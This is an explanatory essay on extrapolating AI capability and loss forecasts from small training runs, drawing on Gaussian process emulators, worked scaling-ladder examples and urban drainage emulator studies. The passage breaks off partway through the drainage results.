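# Extrapolating AI capability evaluations from small training runs: lessons from Gaussian process emulators

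## Emulators, training runs and the problem they share

An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of a slow computer model, or simulator. Scientists run the simulator a limited number of times, fit a statistical model to the results, and use that model wherever the simulator would take too long. Developers of large AI models do something similar when they train a series of small models and use the scores to predict how a much larger one will perform. Emulation is the older practice, and its users have had time to learn how predictions go wrong outside the range of the data. Their experience is relevant to AI because a prediction about a larger model is almost by definition outside that range.

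### Simulators and emulators

*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) treats a simulator as a function, y = f(x), where x is a list of input settings and y is the output. For a climate model, the inputs include future greenhouse gas emissions, and the outputs include temperature and rainfall across the globe. One such model, CESM2, takes about 2,000 core hours on a supercomputer to simulate one year, according to *FaIRGP* (Bouabid, Sejdinovic and Watson-Parris, 2023). (A core hour is one processor core working for one hour.) Simulating a century therefore takes about 200,000 core hours, and a study of many emission paths needs many simulated centuries. Climate emulators can simulate thousands of years in under a minute on an ordinary personal computer, because they leave out the fluid dynamics of air and ocean and follow only a few quantities, such as surface temperature.

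Even a quick simulator can be too slow if answering a question takes enough runs. Ellis, Iskandar and colleagues (2018), in *Active learning for efficiently training emulators of computationally expensive mathematical models*, describe a model of prostate cancer screening that takes a few minutes to evaluate each screening strategy. A health authority might care about more than ten million strategies, and an earlier team had evaluated 35 of them. O'Hagan gives an example with 15 inputs, where an emulator built from 250 simulator runs showed how the output depended on each input. A standard method would have needed 15,360 runs to produce part of that analysis with the same accuracy.

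The idea goes back to the 1980s. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) reviewed the early work and proposed modelling a simulator's output as if a random process had produced it. Most of these simulators are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. The probability describes the scientist's uncertainty about the output at inputs nobody has run yet.

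The usual random process for this purpose is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. It extends the normal distribution, which describes one uncertain number by a mean and a spread, to a whole uncertain curve. The value at every input has a normal distribution, and the values at different inputs are correlated. A prior mean and a kernel together define a GP. The prior mean is the curve assumed before any data arrive, and Mohammadi, Challenor and Goodfellow (2018), in *Emulating dynamic non-linear simulators using Gaussian processes*, describe it as the modeller's prior belief about the shape of the function. The kernel is a function that gives how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, typically high for neighbours and close to zero for inputs far apart.

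Updating the GP on the simulator's runs gives a prediction with error bars at every input. The error bars shrink to zero at inputs the simulator has already run and widen with distance from them. Far enough away, the runs carry no information, so the prediction returns to the prior mean.

According to O'Hagan, an emulator should reproduce the known outputs exactly and give a plausible value with realistic error bars everywhere else. An ordinary regression line fails the first requirement because it seldom passes through the points. In O'Hagan's experience, neural networks tend to fail the second by understating the uncertainty. To check the error bars, one can run the simulator at new inputs and measure the share of true values that fall inside them. This share, called the coverage, should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

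Even a perfect emulator would reproduce the errors of its simulator. The discrepancy is the systematic gap between a simplified model and the thing it describes, and statisticians often model it with a separate GP.

### Inside and outside the data

Interpolation means predicting at inputs inside the range of the training data, and extrapolation means predicting outside it. With one input, the range runs from the smallest value tried to the largest. With several inputs, it is the region that the training runs enclose.

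People who build emulators can usually arrange to interpolate, because they choose which inputs to run (the design runs). O'Hagan advises spreading these evenly over the whole region of interest. Ellis and colleagues go further and put design runs at the extreme corners of the region, so that every input anyone will later ask about lies between inputs already tried. O'Hagan's demonstration shows why this precaution is worthwhile. On a simple wavy function of one input, five runs make the uncertainty between them negligible, but the uncertainty climbs steeply just outside the outermost runs.

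### What AI developers want to predict

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Users care more about what the model can do, which developers measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, such as the school-level math word problems in GSM8K, and benchmark accuracy is the share of them the model gets right.

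Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. This is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public description of one mid-sized model, lists 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion tokens, which gives about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, close to the 3 × 10²⁰ in the title. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by drafters of the Act's code of practice.

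A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss or accuracy to its training compute, its size or its data. The best-known version, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recount, predicts the pretraining loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, at rates set by α and β. If a developer always splits a compute budget C optimally between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of C, with exponent −αβ/(α+β). On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate to larger budgets.

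To estimate the constants, developers train a scaling ladder, a series of models made with the same recipe at increasing compute. The 6.7-billion-parameter model above is part of an open ladder named Delphi. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that Delphi consists of 81 small runs at seven compute budgets, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and seven larger runs of up to 10²³ FLOPs that the fit does not use.

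The most obvious reason to predict a large model's results is the cost of training it. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* reports estimates of hundreds of millions to a billion dollars for each training run of a leading model, so developers would like to train it only once. They also want to compare training recipes without training a full-size model for each one.

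Safety teams have a different reason to want forecasts. A model can be dangerous to test, or even to have, before anyone knows what it can do. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable forecasts of benchmark accuracy would help these teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. Such forecasts are difficult because loss declines smoothly while an ability can appear abruptly, according to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026). Some developers already use small runs to decide whether a large one goes ahead. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards good answers) on hold while it studied model behaviour in smaller runs.

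Evaluation can be slow too. Studies that measure how much a model would help a person do harm use human volunteers and can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating the result for each new model from a weighted sum of its scores on public benchmarks, and keeping the human trials for spot checks and for cases where the estimate crosses a threshold. The weighted sum functions as an emulator, with the human study as the simulator.

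### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the two practices match up closely enough for a table.

| Emulation | AI development |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Train a model, then evaluate it |
| Input parameters | Compute, model size and amount of data |
| Output | Pretraining loss or benchmark accuracy |
| Design runs | Small models on a scaling ladder |
| Emulator | Scaling law |

The differences matter at least as much, and the largest is where the target lies relative to the available runs. An emulator builder can surround the inputs of interest with design runs, but an AI developer has to extrapolate, because the purpose of the small runs is to avoid paying for runs at the target size. Delphi's small runs span about two powers of ten in compute, and its largest run lies almost two and a half powers of ten beyond them, so the extrapolation is longer than the range of the data.

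Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, where the predicted loss depends mostly on E, because their estimates of E varied widely. Extrapolation over such a distance can still work for loss, and the Marin team's forecast for the largest Delphi run came within 0.2%. Accuracy on a hard benchmark is harder to extrapolate because small models score at the floor, a near-zero or chance-level score that hardly changes from one small model to the next. The Delphi models stay at the floor on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs.

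There is usually no run near the target either, so a developer can't apply the standard check, O'Hagan's test of an emulator, which is to run the simulator at new inputs and compare the results with the predictions. The developer can hold back the larger runs in the ladder and predict those, which is useful, but it tests a shorter extrapolation than the one to full size. The coverage of a forecast's error bars at full size stays unknown until the developer has paid for the full-size run. Often the forecast has no error bars to check. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that earlier methods of extrapolating scaling laws did not estimate uncertainty.

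Training and evaluation are also noisy, whereas the classic simulator is deterministic. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values and the order of its data, end with slightly different losses. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 existing models and concluded that, because of seed noise, the best achievable error is about 4%. They considered predictions with errors of up to 20% still useful for making decisions. Benchmark scores are also noisy, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Noise is the easiest of the differences to handle, because a GP can include a noise term and we can estimate its size from repeated runs.

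A change of recipe is a bigger problem. A climate emulator predicts the output of the same code that produced its design runs. In AI, the "simulator" is the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, training data mixture, optimiser and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the developer picks before training). Developers keep improving recipes, so a law fitted to last year's small models describes last year's recipe. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have similar capabilities, but that evidence applies only when the pretraining data stay fixed. A team that improves its data between the small runs and the large one can no longer assume that equal loss means similar capabilities.

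The recipe can also change unintentionally. Small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, and large ones much less so, which means that the trend across a badly tuned ladder partly reflects the tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 hyperparameter settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

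### What to assume where there are no data

A GP returns to its prior mean far from the data, so an extrapolation depends heavily on how the modeller chose that mean, and modellers choose it in different ways.

A data-driven emulator learns from simulator outputs alone, without the simulator's equations. Its prior mean may be a constant or a straight line, and its kernel assumes little more than smoothness. A mechanistic prior is a prior mean or kernel derived from equations that describe how the system works. For example, Bouabid and colleagues build a GP whose correlations follow from the equations of an energy balance model, which calculates the Earth's temperature from the heat coming in, going out and passing into the ocean. An empirical formula is a curve shape that people use because it has fitted past data, without deriving it from how the system works. The scaling law above, as most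 developers use it, is an empirical formula.

These categories overlap in practice. O'Hagan remarks that nearly all models of physical processes contain equations whose form or coefficients came from fitting data. Energy balance models, for example, divide the climate into a few boxes whose heat capacities nobody can calculate, so modellers tune those values. The approaches can also be combined. O'Hagan recommends fitting a simple regression first, then using a GP to model what the regression misses. *Meta Models* (2026) does much the same for AI, training a predictor on the residuals of a scaling law.

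Models built on scientific equations are usually thought to extrapolate better than purely statistical ones. Paulo, in the lecture slides *Calibration and Validation of Computer Models*, holds that models with science built in are crucial beyond the range of the data, and that statistical models are typically less trustworthy there. If a system obeys the same laws outside the data as inside, equations that express those laws should still hold, whereas there is no such reason to trust a curve that merely fits the data. However, the equations inside an emulator are nearly always a simplification, and their discrepancy from the real system also carries over and may grow. A data-driven emulator can learn what the simplified equations leave out, at least where it has runs to learn from.

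In some cases in hydrology, climate science and nuclear physics, researchers know the simulator's equations and have compared emulators that use them with emulators that don't. These comparisons can show how much a mechanistic prior improves predictions outside the training range and how much it worsens them inside. For AI, the question is then whether a scaling law fitted to small models can be trusted far beyond their size, as a physical equation sometimes can be outside the range of its data, or only as far as a well-fitting curve can.

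## What a Gaussian process predicts outside its data: a worked example

A GP's prediction is its prior mean plus a correction learned from the training runs. Some algebra shows how quickly the correction fades past the last run, and a small invented scaling ladder shows how much error a badly chosen prior mean can cause.

### How a Gaussian process updates on data

Take the case of one run first. The simulator returned y₁ at input x₁, where the prior mean was m(x₁), and the value at a new input x* has correlation ρ with the value at x₁. The updated mean and variance at x* are

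mean = m(x*) + ρ (y₁ − m(x₁))

variance = s² (1 − ρ²)

where s is the prior standard deviation, the typical distance between the function and its prior mean. If the run came in 0.5 above the prior mean and ρ is 0.8, the prediction at x* rises by 0.4. If ρ is zero, the run changes nothing.

With n runs the formulas have the same shape, as Mohammadi and colleagues set out:

mean = m(x*) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

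variance = s² − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

The list y holds the n outputs, and m holds the prior mean at the same n inputs. K is an n-by-n table of the covariances between every pair of runs, and k lists the covariances between x* and each run. A covariance here is a correlation multiplied by s². Neighbouring runs carry much the same information, and the inverse K⁻¹ prevents double counting it. The variance formula contains no outputs, so once the modeller has fixed s and the kernel, the error bars depend only on where the runs are. A run that contradicts the prior mean does not widen them.

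These formulas assume a simulator without noise. For noisy outputs, *Efficient emulation of relativistic heavy ion collisions with transfer learning* (Liyanage, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, so the prediction passes near the data points instead of through them. According to the paper, modellers typically set the prior mean to a constant, then estimate that constant, s and the kernel's other settings by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed outputs most probable.

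### How the correction fades

Most emulators use a stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference between two inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues compare three. The exponential kernel gives jagged curves that are not differentiable anywhere, the Matérn 3/2 kernel gives curves that are differentiable once but not twice, and the squared-exponential kernel gives infinitely differentiable curves. With all three, the correlation between outputs falls towards zero as their inputs move apart. Far from the data, every entry of k is therefore close to zero, so both correction terms approach zero and the GP returns to its prior, with mean m(x*) and variance s².

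For the exponential kernel we can work out the return exactly. The correlation between inputs x and x′ is exp(−|x − x′|/l), where l is the length-scale, the distance over which correlation falls to 37%. Let x* lie a distance d past the last run, x_n. The path from x* to any earlier run goes through x_n, so each covariance in k equals the matching covariance for x_n multiplied by exp(−d/l). In other words, k is a shrunken copy of the last column of K. Multiplying K⁻¹ by that column gives a list of zeros with a single 1 at the end, so every run except the last drops out:

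mean = m(x*) + exp(−d/l) (y_n − m(x_n))

variance = s² (1 − exp(−2d/l))

Only the last run's distance from the prior mean affects predictions beyond the data, and its effect shrinks quickly. The prediction keeps 37% of that distance one length-scale past the last run, 14% after two and 5% after three. The error bars reach 93% of their full width after one length-scale and 99% after two, and barely grow after that.

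### A four-run ladder

Suppose a developer trains four models at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs and wants the loss at 10²³. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the compute, and let the true loss be

L = 1.8 + 1.6 × 10^(−0.15(x − 18))

The 1.8 is the irreducible error, E. Without noise, the four runs have losses of 3.40, 2.93, 2.60 and 2.37, and the developer wants to predict the loss at the target, which is 2.08. The target is two orders of magnitude beyond the last run, a slightly smaller gap than the one between the small Delphi models and the largest.

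Three emulators use the same exponential kernel, with l = 1 and s = 0.1, and differ only in their prior means. All three pass exactly through the four runs. Their error bars depend only on the kernel and the inputs, so each emulator's 95% interval at the target is its own prediction plus or minus 0.19.

The first emulator has a constant prior mean, set to the average of the four losses, 2.83. The last run lies 0.46 below that average, and the prediction keeps 14% of that gap, or 0.06, which gives 2.76. The emulator therefore predicts that the loss will rise, although it fell at every step in the data. Repeating the last observation, 2.37, would have given less than half the error. A smoother kernel barely helps, since the squared-exponential kernel with the same settings gives 2.75. A longer length-scale can't bring the exponential kernel's prediction below 2.37, because that prediction always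 lies between the constant and the last observation. A data-driven climate emulator drifts back towards its prior mean in the same way at emissions far above those in its training runs.

The second emulator uses the true formula as its prior mean. The last run lies exactly on that curve, so the emulator applies no correction and predicts 2.08.

The third Gaussian process has nearly the right formula as its prior mean, a power law that omits the constant term, L = 3.40 × 10^(−0.0524(x − 18)). Its two parameters are set so that the curve passes through the first and last runs, and it appears to fit well between them.

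| Training compute (FLOPs) | True loss | Power law without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.60 | 2.67 |
| 10²¹ | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 10²³ (target) | 2.08 | 1.86 |

The curve misses the two middle runs by 0.08 and 0.07, and the GP's correction removes these errors. At the target, the GP predicts 1.86, which is 0.22 too low. Its 95% interval, 1.67 to 2.05, excludes the true value of 2.08. Fitting the curve through only the end points did not cause this error, since a least-squares power law fitted to all four runs leads to 1.84, which is also too low.

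If the developer estimates s by maximum likelihood instead of fixing it at 0.1, and keeps l = 1, the intervals change. With the constant mean, the runs lie far from 2.83 and the estimate is 0.38. The interval becomes 2.02–3.51, which barely includes the true value and is too wide to be of much use. With the power law, the runs lie so close to the curve that the estimate is 0.05. The interval narrows to 1.76–1.96 and misses the true value by more than before. The error bars depend on how well the formula fits inside the range, so a wrong formula that fits well there gives a narrow interval around a wrong forecast.

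The exponent between neighbouring runs falls from 0.064 to 0.052 to 0.041, whereas a pure power law has the same exponent everywhere. A developer who checked would see the curve flattening, which is a warning sign, but even 1% noise in each loss could easily produce a drop of that size from one pair to the next.

Noise also makes forecasts from the correct formula less reliable, because in practice the developer has to estimate its constants. If the developer draws a curve of the correct form through the last three runs, an error of +0.01 in the loss at 10²¹ gives an estimated irreducible error of 1.91 and a predicted loss of 2.12 at the target. An error of −0.01 gives 1.67 and 2.04. Lourie and colleagues' repeated fits showed the same instability, though in this example the forecast changes much less than the estimated irreducible error.

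### From loss to accuracy

An error of 0.22 in loss may not sound like much. Its effect on a benchmark score depends on where the model sits on the curve that connects loss with accuracy. Let the invented benchmark have the S-shaped curve

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(8(L − 2.1)))

Accuracy is near zero at high loss, reaches 50% at a loss of 2.1 and approaches 100% as loss falls further. The four small models score about 0.003%, 0.1%, 1.8% and 10.5%. The true accuracy at the target is 53%.

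| Prior mean | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.76 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| True formula | 2.08 | 53% | 19% to 84% |
| Power law without the constant | 1.86 | 87% | 59% to 97% |

The power law predicts that the target model will solve nearly nine in ten problems, but it will actually solve about half. The constant mean predicts that the target model will solve almost none, fewer than the largest model in the ladder already solves.

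The slope of the curve explains the magnification. At accuracy A, accuracy falls at a rate of 8A(1 − A) per unit of loss. This rate is largest at 50%, where an error of 0.01 in loss moves accuracy by two percentage points. Near the floor the slope is almost zero, so the same error has almost no effect on accuracy. The power law's prediction of the loss at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is off by 0.08, which changes the predicted accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its accuracy errors are below one point at all four runs in the ladder but 34 points at the target, so checking the forecast method on the small models' scores would have revealed almost nothing about the error at the target.

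Even the developer with the true formula gets an interval from 19% to 84%, because the loss interval, though only 0.39 wide, covers most of the steep part of the curve.

### Adding a discrepancy to an imperfect model

The power law without its constant is an imperfect model, and statisticians have a standard way to use one. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with simulators that have unknown parameters, which scientists adjust until the output matches observations. After this adjustment, called calibration, the usual practice was to predict with the fitted values as if the simulator were now correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed writing each observation as a sum instead:

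observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here η is the simulator, θ stands for its parameters, and δ is the discrepancy that remains even at the best parameter values. They gave δ a GP with a prior mean of zero and estimated θ and δ together. One of their test cases was a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia. (A related model of theirs uses the same kind of sum to link a cheap simulator to an expensive one.)

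A model plus a zero-mean GP is a GP whose prior mean is the model, so everything about the ladder applies here too. Inside the range, the runs determine δ, the gap between the model and the true values, and the sum is accurate. Far outside, the estimate of δ returns to zero and the forecast is the calibrated model's alone. For the power law, the actual δ is −0.08 and −0.07 at the middle runs, zero at the ends and +0.22 at the target. A developer who assumed that the gaps inside the range would persist would have lowered a forecast that was already too low.

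### When an imperfect model can be trusted

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied this problem with a simple example. A machine turns effort x into work y. In theory y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. But friction takes a growing share of the work as effort increases, so the actual work done is 0.65x/(1 + x/20).

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) fits the straight line with no discrepancy term. From 11 observations with effort between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β is 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029. From 91 observations it is 0.571 with a standard error of 0.012, so the extra data mostly make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the range of the data, because no single straight line is right everywhere. With unlimited data, it settles at 0.605 for efforts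 up to 2, 0.565 for efforts up to 4, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

Another of O'Hagan's examples is closer to a forecast. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gets the shape roughly right but wrongly treats the cooling as exponential. When fitted to 91 readings from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard error of 1.6. The true peak is 12.2. When the readings extend past the peak, the same simulator predicts 11.9, which is close, but the standard error of 0.08 is still far too small.

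Adding a GP discrepancy to the model of the machine partly fixes this. O'Hagan reports that the prediction at x = 1.5, inside the data, becomes accurate and improves as data accumulate. The range of plausible values for β widens, which better reflects the uncertainty, but it still excludes the true value of 0.65. At x = 6, more data don't help because they all come from x below 4. The prediction there happens to be acceptable, but it gets worse at larger x.

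The reason is that observations show only the sum of the model and its discrepancy, so for any value of β, however absurd, some δ makes the sum fit perfectly. Even unlimited data inside the range would determine only the machine's true curve there, not β or anything beyond the range. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. In *Uncertainty quantification*, Wilkinson criticizes the whole approach more harshly, arguing that the prior keeps influencing the answer however much data arrive, and that a GP prior is too complicated for anyone to understand fully what they have assumed. The method is better at prediction than at estimating parameters. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) acknowledges that the method sometimes gives unreasonable parameter values, but shows that, under certain assumptions, its predictions of the physical system approach the truth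 as data accumulate. As the machine example shows, this helps little when all the data lie on one side of the target.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's remedy is to supply real knowledge about the discrepancy δ. They required δ to be zero and flat at x = 0 and to slope downwards at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, because an engineer knows that friction losses are negligible at very low effort and grow from there. With these constraints, the analysis recovered the true efficiency. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging". Wilkinson comments that the remedy is great if you have the information.

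Knowing the true parameter value is not enough either. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The straight line with the true efficiency predicts 3.9, while the line with the wrong efficiency of 0.565 predicts 3.4. The wrong value gives the better forecast because tuning it to the data absorbed some of the friction. A close fit inside the range of the data is therefore not enough reason to trust an imperfect model outside it. Either the model's discrepancy must stay small there, for a reason that does not depend on the data, or the modeller must know enough about how the discrepancy grows to correct for it.

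For the ladder, the useful knowledge would be that some loss is irreducible. A pure power law falls towards zero, so at some scale it must drop below the true loss, and beyond that scale δ is positive. The developer can infer from this the direction of the error at very large scale, but not the compute at which it begins or its size at 10²³.

### Other kernels

A modeller can also build knowledge of this kind into the kernel. Jaiswal, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties*, ask only for a rough judgement that a theory is more reliable in one region than in another. They express it with a non-stationary kernel, one that depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the distance between them:

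K(x, x′) = c² (x x′)^r exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²))

The discrepancy is zero at x = 0, and its typical size grows as x^r. In their first test, a ball falls for one second and the model ignores air resistance, so the model starts out correct and gets worse as the ball speeds up. Without a discrepancy term, the estimates of gravity and initial speed were wrong, and their stated uncertainty shrank as the team added measurements of velocity and acceleration. With the kernel above, the estimates came close to the true values. In simulated collisions of gold nuclei, leaving out the discrepancy produced an estimate of the fluid's viscosity (relative to its entropy) that was about 40% too high, with a small stated uncertainty.

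These tests concern parameters. In extrapolation, the same kernel differs from a stationary one in its variance, which keeps growing with x instead of levelling off at s². Its exponential factor still makes the correction to the mean fade, so the forecast returns to the prior mean.

If r is 1 and the length-scale is very long, the kernel reduces to the linear kernel, c²xx′, which describes straight lines through the origin with an unknown slope. A GP with this kernel continues its fitted line instead of returning to its prior mean, and its error bars widen in proportion to x. This is no advantage if the linear trend is wrong. On the invented ladder, a linear kernel with an unknown intercept and a little noise would roughly reproduce the least-squares line, which gives 1.63 at the target. That is a bigger error than the power law's, and the line reaches a loss of zero, an impossible value,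 just before 10²⁸ FLOPs.

A more cautious choice is to model the discrepancy as a random walk, with independent steps as compute grows. The kernel is then proportional to the smaller of the two inputs, measured from the start of the ladder. Past the last run, the GP predicts that the discrepancy keeps its latest value, with a variance that grows in proportion to the distance. With a constant prior mean, the forecast repeats the last observation, while with the power law as the prior mean it is still 1.86. If the variance grows as fast as the exponential kernel's does just past the last run, by 0.02 per power of ten, the 95% interval at the target widens to between 1.47 and 2.25, which now contains the true loss. The accuracy curve converts that interval to a range of 23% to 99%.

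## Urban drainage: the data-driven emulator wins inside the range

When a simulator solves differential equations, a modeller can derive the emulator's prior mean and kernel from a simplified version of those equations instead of choosing them for convenience. Hydrologists proposed building emulators this way in 2011 and tried it on a simple watershed model. By 2016 they had applied it to city sewers. *Appraisal of data-driven and mechanistic emulators of nonlinear hydrodynamic urban drainage simulators* (Carbajal, Leitão and colleagues, 2017) compared these emulators with data-driven ones trained on the same simulator runs.

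Their simulator was the US Environmental Protection Agency's Storm Water Management Model (SWMM), which calculates how rain runs off streets and roofs and flows through a network of pipes. A single run may take only seconds, but that is too slow for a controller that operates gates and storage basins, because it has to compare thousands of possible actions during a storm.

### A prior derived from a differential equation

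*Mechanism-based emulation of dynamic simulation models* (Reichert, White and colleagues, 2011) proposed the method because standard Gaussian process (GP) emulators did not use what modellers knew about the simulator and had numerical problems when an output had many closely spaced time points. *A Mechanistic Dynamic Emulator* (Albert, 2011) then derived the resulting GP analytically.

The method starts from a linear differential equation that roughly imitates the simulator. For each of their drainage areas, Carbajal and colleagues used a linear reservoir, a tank that empties at a rate proportional to its water level:

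dh/dt = −κh + cR(t) + ξ(t)

Here h is the water level, R(t) is the rainfall, κ is the release rate and c converts rain into water level. ξ(t) is white noise, a random push at each moment, independent of all the others. It represents whatever the tank model leaves out, such as pipes that fill up.

Without the noise, the equation has an exact solution, and this becomes the prior mean:

m(t) = h₀ e^(−κt) + c ∫₀ᵗ e^(−κ(t−τ)) R(τ) dτ

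The starting level h₀ drains away exponentially, and so does the rain that falls at each later moment τ.

The kernel comes from the noise. Each random push also drains away at the rate κ, so the levels at two times, t and r, are correlated because both contain the remains of every push before the earlier time. If the starting level is known, adding up these remains gives

k(t, r) = (σ²/2κ) (e^(−κ|t−r|) − e^(−κ(t+r)))

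where σ is the strength of the noise. The second term soon becomes negligible, and the first is the exponential kernel from the invented ladder, with a length-scale of 1/κ. On the ladder the length-scale was an arbitrary choice, but here it is the time the tank takes to drain to 37% of its level. If the tank hardly drains at all, the formula becomes the random-walk kernel.

The same derivation works for any linear differential equation whose response to a single brief push (its Green's function) is known. It depends on the fact that a linear operation on a GP produces another GP, which *Ghost tasking for parametrized Gaussian Processes solving linear differential equations* (2026) also uses. Nonlinear operations generally don't produce one, so the method needs a linear equation even when the simulator is nonlinear. Albert's test case was a small hydrological model with stores for soil water,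 groundwater and river water. The model relates the water in the soil to the share of the land that is saturated by a curve, which Albert replaced with a straight line.

In *Linear Latent Force Models using Gaussian Processes*, Álvarez, Luengo and Lawrence (2011) derived kernels from differential equations for motion capture, computational biology and geostatistics. They wanted a compromise between purely data-driven models and purely mechanistic ones, which have to specify every interaction in the system.

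So far the emulator describes a single run. To learn from n runs, the modeller makes n + 1 copies of the tank, one for each run and one for the new parameter values to predict. The copies have separate equations but correlated noise, and the correlation is stronger for copies with similar parameter values. If matching a run required an upward correction two hours into the storm, the emulator applies a similar correction at nearby parameter values. For parameter values far from every run, the correction vanishes and the prediction returns to the prior mean, which is the tank's own solution.

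The modeller also has to decide how the tank's constants depend on the simulator's parameters. For the Swiss town of Adliswil, Machac, Reichert and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Bayesian inference in hydrological modeling with a mechanistic emulator*, simplified Manning's equation, an engineering formula for flow over rough surfaces, to get

κ = k w√s / (A n r)

Water leaves faster if the ground slope s is steeper or the flow paths are wider (w), and more slowly if the ground is rougher (n). A is the area, r is the share of it that is impervious, and k is a fitted constant. The team knew the true area, 1.63 km², but fitted A to the simulator runs so that it could partly compensate for the pipes and infiltration that the tank omits. The fitted values were 4.5 to 5.1 km², about three times the true area. In O'Hagan's machine example, the fitted efficiency was wrong in much the same way,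 because it compensated for friction that the model left out.

A modeller who doesn't want to rely on such a formula can fit κ and c separately to each run by least squares and then learn how they vary with the simulator's parameters.

The last step is to condition the whole set of copies on the simulator's output, using the same updating formulas as for any other GP. If the simulator really is linear, the emulator is exact. The main drawback is that K now has a row for every time point of every run, so 200 runs of 52 time points each make it a 10,400 by 10,400 table.

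### An emulator made from the output curves

The data-driven emulator in Carbajal and colleagues' comparison uses no equations from the simulator. Each run produces a curve of water level or flow over time, and the method assumes that a weighted sum of a few basic shapes can approximate any such curve:

y(t, γ) ≈ β₁(γ) φ₁(t) + β₂(γ) φ₂(t) + … + β_q(γ) φ_q(t)

The φs are the shapes, the βs are their weights, and γ stands for the simulator's parameters. The modeller finds the shapes by putting the training curves side by side in a matrix and factorizing it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) orders the shapes by how much of the variation between curves they account for, so the modeller can keep only the first few. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) is similar but requires every shape and weight to be zero or more, which suits quantities such as water depth.

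The factorization also gives the weights for each training run, and a GP interpolates each weight between the parameter values already tried. To predict a new run, the emulator adds up the shapes using the interpolated weights and draws straight lines between the time points in the data.

Both emulators therefore use Gaussian processes, but they start from different assumptions. The mechanistic emulator uses the tank equation to relate the level at one time to the level at another. The data-driven emulator takes this relationship from the training curves, and its GPs only have to describe how a few weights vary with the parameters. It still reflects the physics, because SWMM's equations produced those curves.

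### Results for two catchments

Carbajal and colleagues tested the emulators on SWMM models of two urban catchments, each an area that drains to a single outlet. For Wartegg, a 2.64 km² catchment in Lucerne, they simulated 24 hours of water levels at the outlet for each of 900 artificial storms, one for every combination of 30 rain intensities (10 to 100 mm per hour) and 30 durations (10 minutes to 4 hours). They trained the emulators on 200 storms and tested them on the other 700.

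They chose these storms to make the catchment behave in a strongly nonlinear way. At an intensity of 41 mm per hour, rain lasting less than about 20 minutes sends a single wave through the outlet. In longer storms, the water level rises to a plateau that lasts until the rain ends. It then drops to a lower plateau, which lasts between four and six hours after a four-hour storm, before declining slowly.

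A linear reservoir can't produce the lower plateau, because its level starts to fall exponentially as soon as the rain stops. Mechanistic emulators based on this reservoir always had an average error of at least 25%. The team therefore passed the reservoir's output through an S-shaped curve fitted to the data, which lets the level flatten, and used this improved version in the comparison.

The Adliswil data consist of 256 runs of one real rain event, with different values for eight physical parameters of the sewer network. Half the runs were for training and half for testing. Machac, Reichert and colleagues (2016) built the mechanistic emulator for this catchment in *Fast mechanism-based emulator of a slow urban hydrodynamic drainage simulator*, and derived its release rate from physical reasoning. Carbajal and colleagues also made a version with the tank's constants fitted to the runs.

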